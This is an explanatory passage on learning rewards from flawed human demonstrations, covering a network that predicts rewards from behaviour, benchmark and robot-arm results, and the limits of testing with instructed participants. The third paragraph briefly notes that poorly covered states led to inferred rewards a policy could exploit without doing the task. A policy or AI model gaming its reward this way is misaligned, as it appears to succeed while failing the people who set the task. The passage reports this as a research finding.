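Examples of behaviour with known rewards can separate the reward from the planner, even if behaviour alone can't. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on such examples to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without needing a model of how people choose. If everyone in the examples did the opposite of what they wanted, the network would learn to predict the opposite of what their behaviour suggested.

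The tests used a gridworld benchmark with six kinds of flawed demonstrator, each with and without random errors. For every kind, plans based on the inferred rewards earned almost as much as plans based on the true ones. In a separate simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward and 0 or less for the imitation methods.

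Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with enough examples and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the true posterior. That average is enough for planning, but the network returns no posterior, so there is no entropy to check. When the labelled states didn't cover the places a policy might explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

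An experimenter can also test coverage with real people by telling them which reward to aim for, as Bobu and colleagues did, and counting how often the robot's 90% sets contain it. But both this test and the trained network rely on people behaving the same way when nobody has told them what to want. People following instructions in a laboratory may be more careful, or may exaggerate to make the goal obvious, and the experimenter can't check this without knowing what people want when left to themselves.
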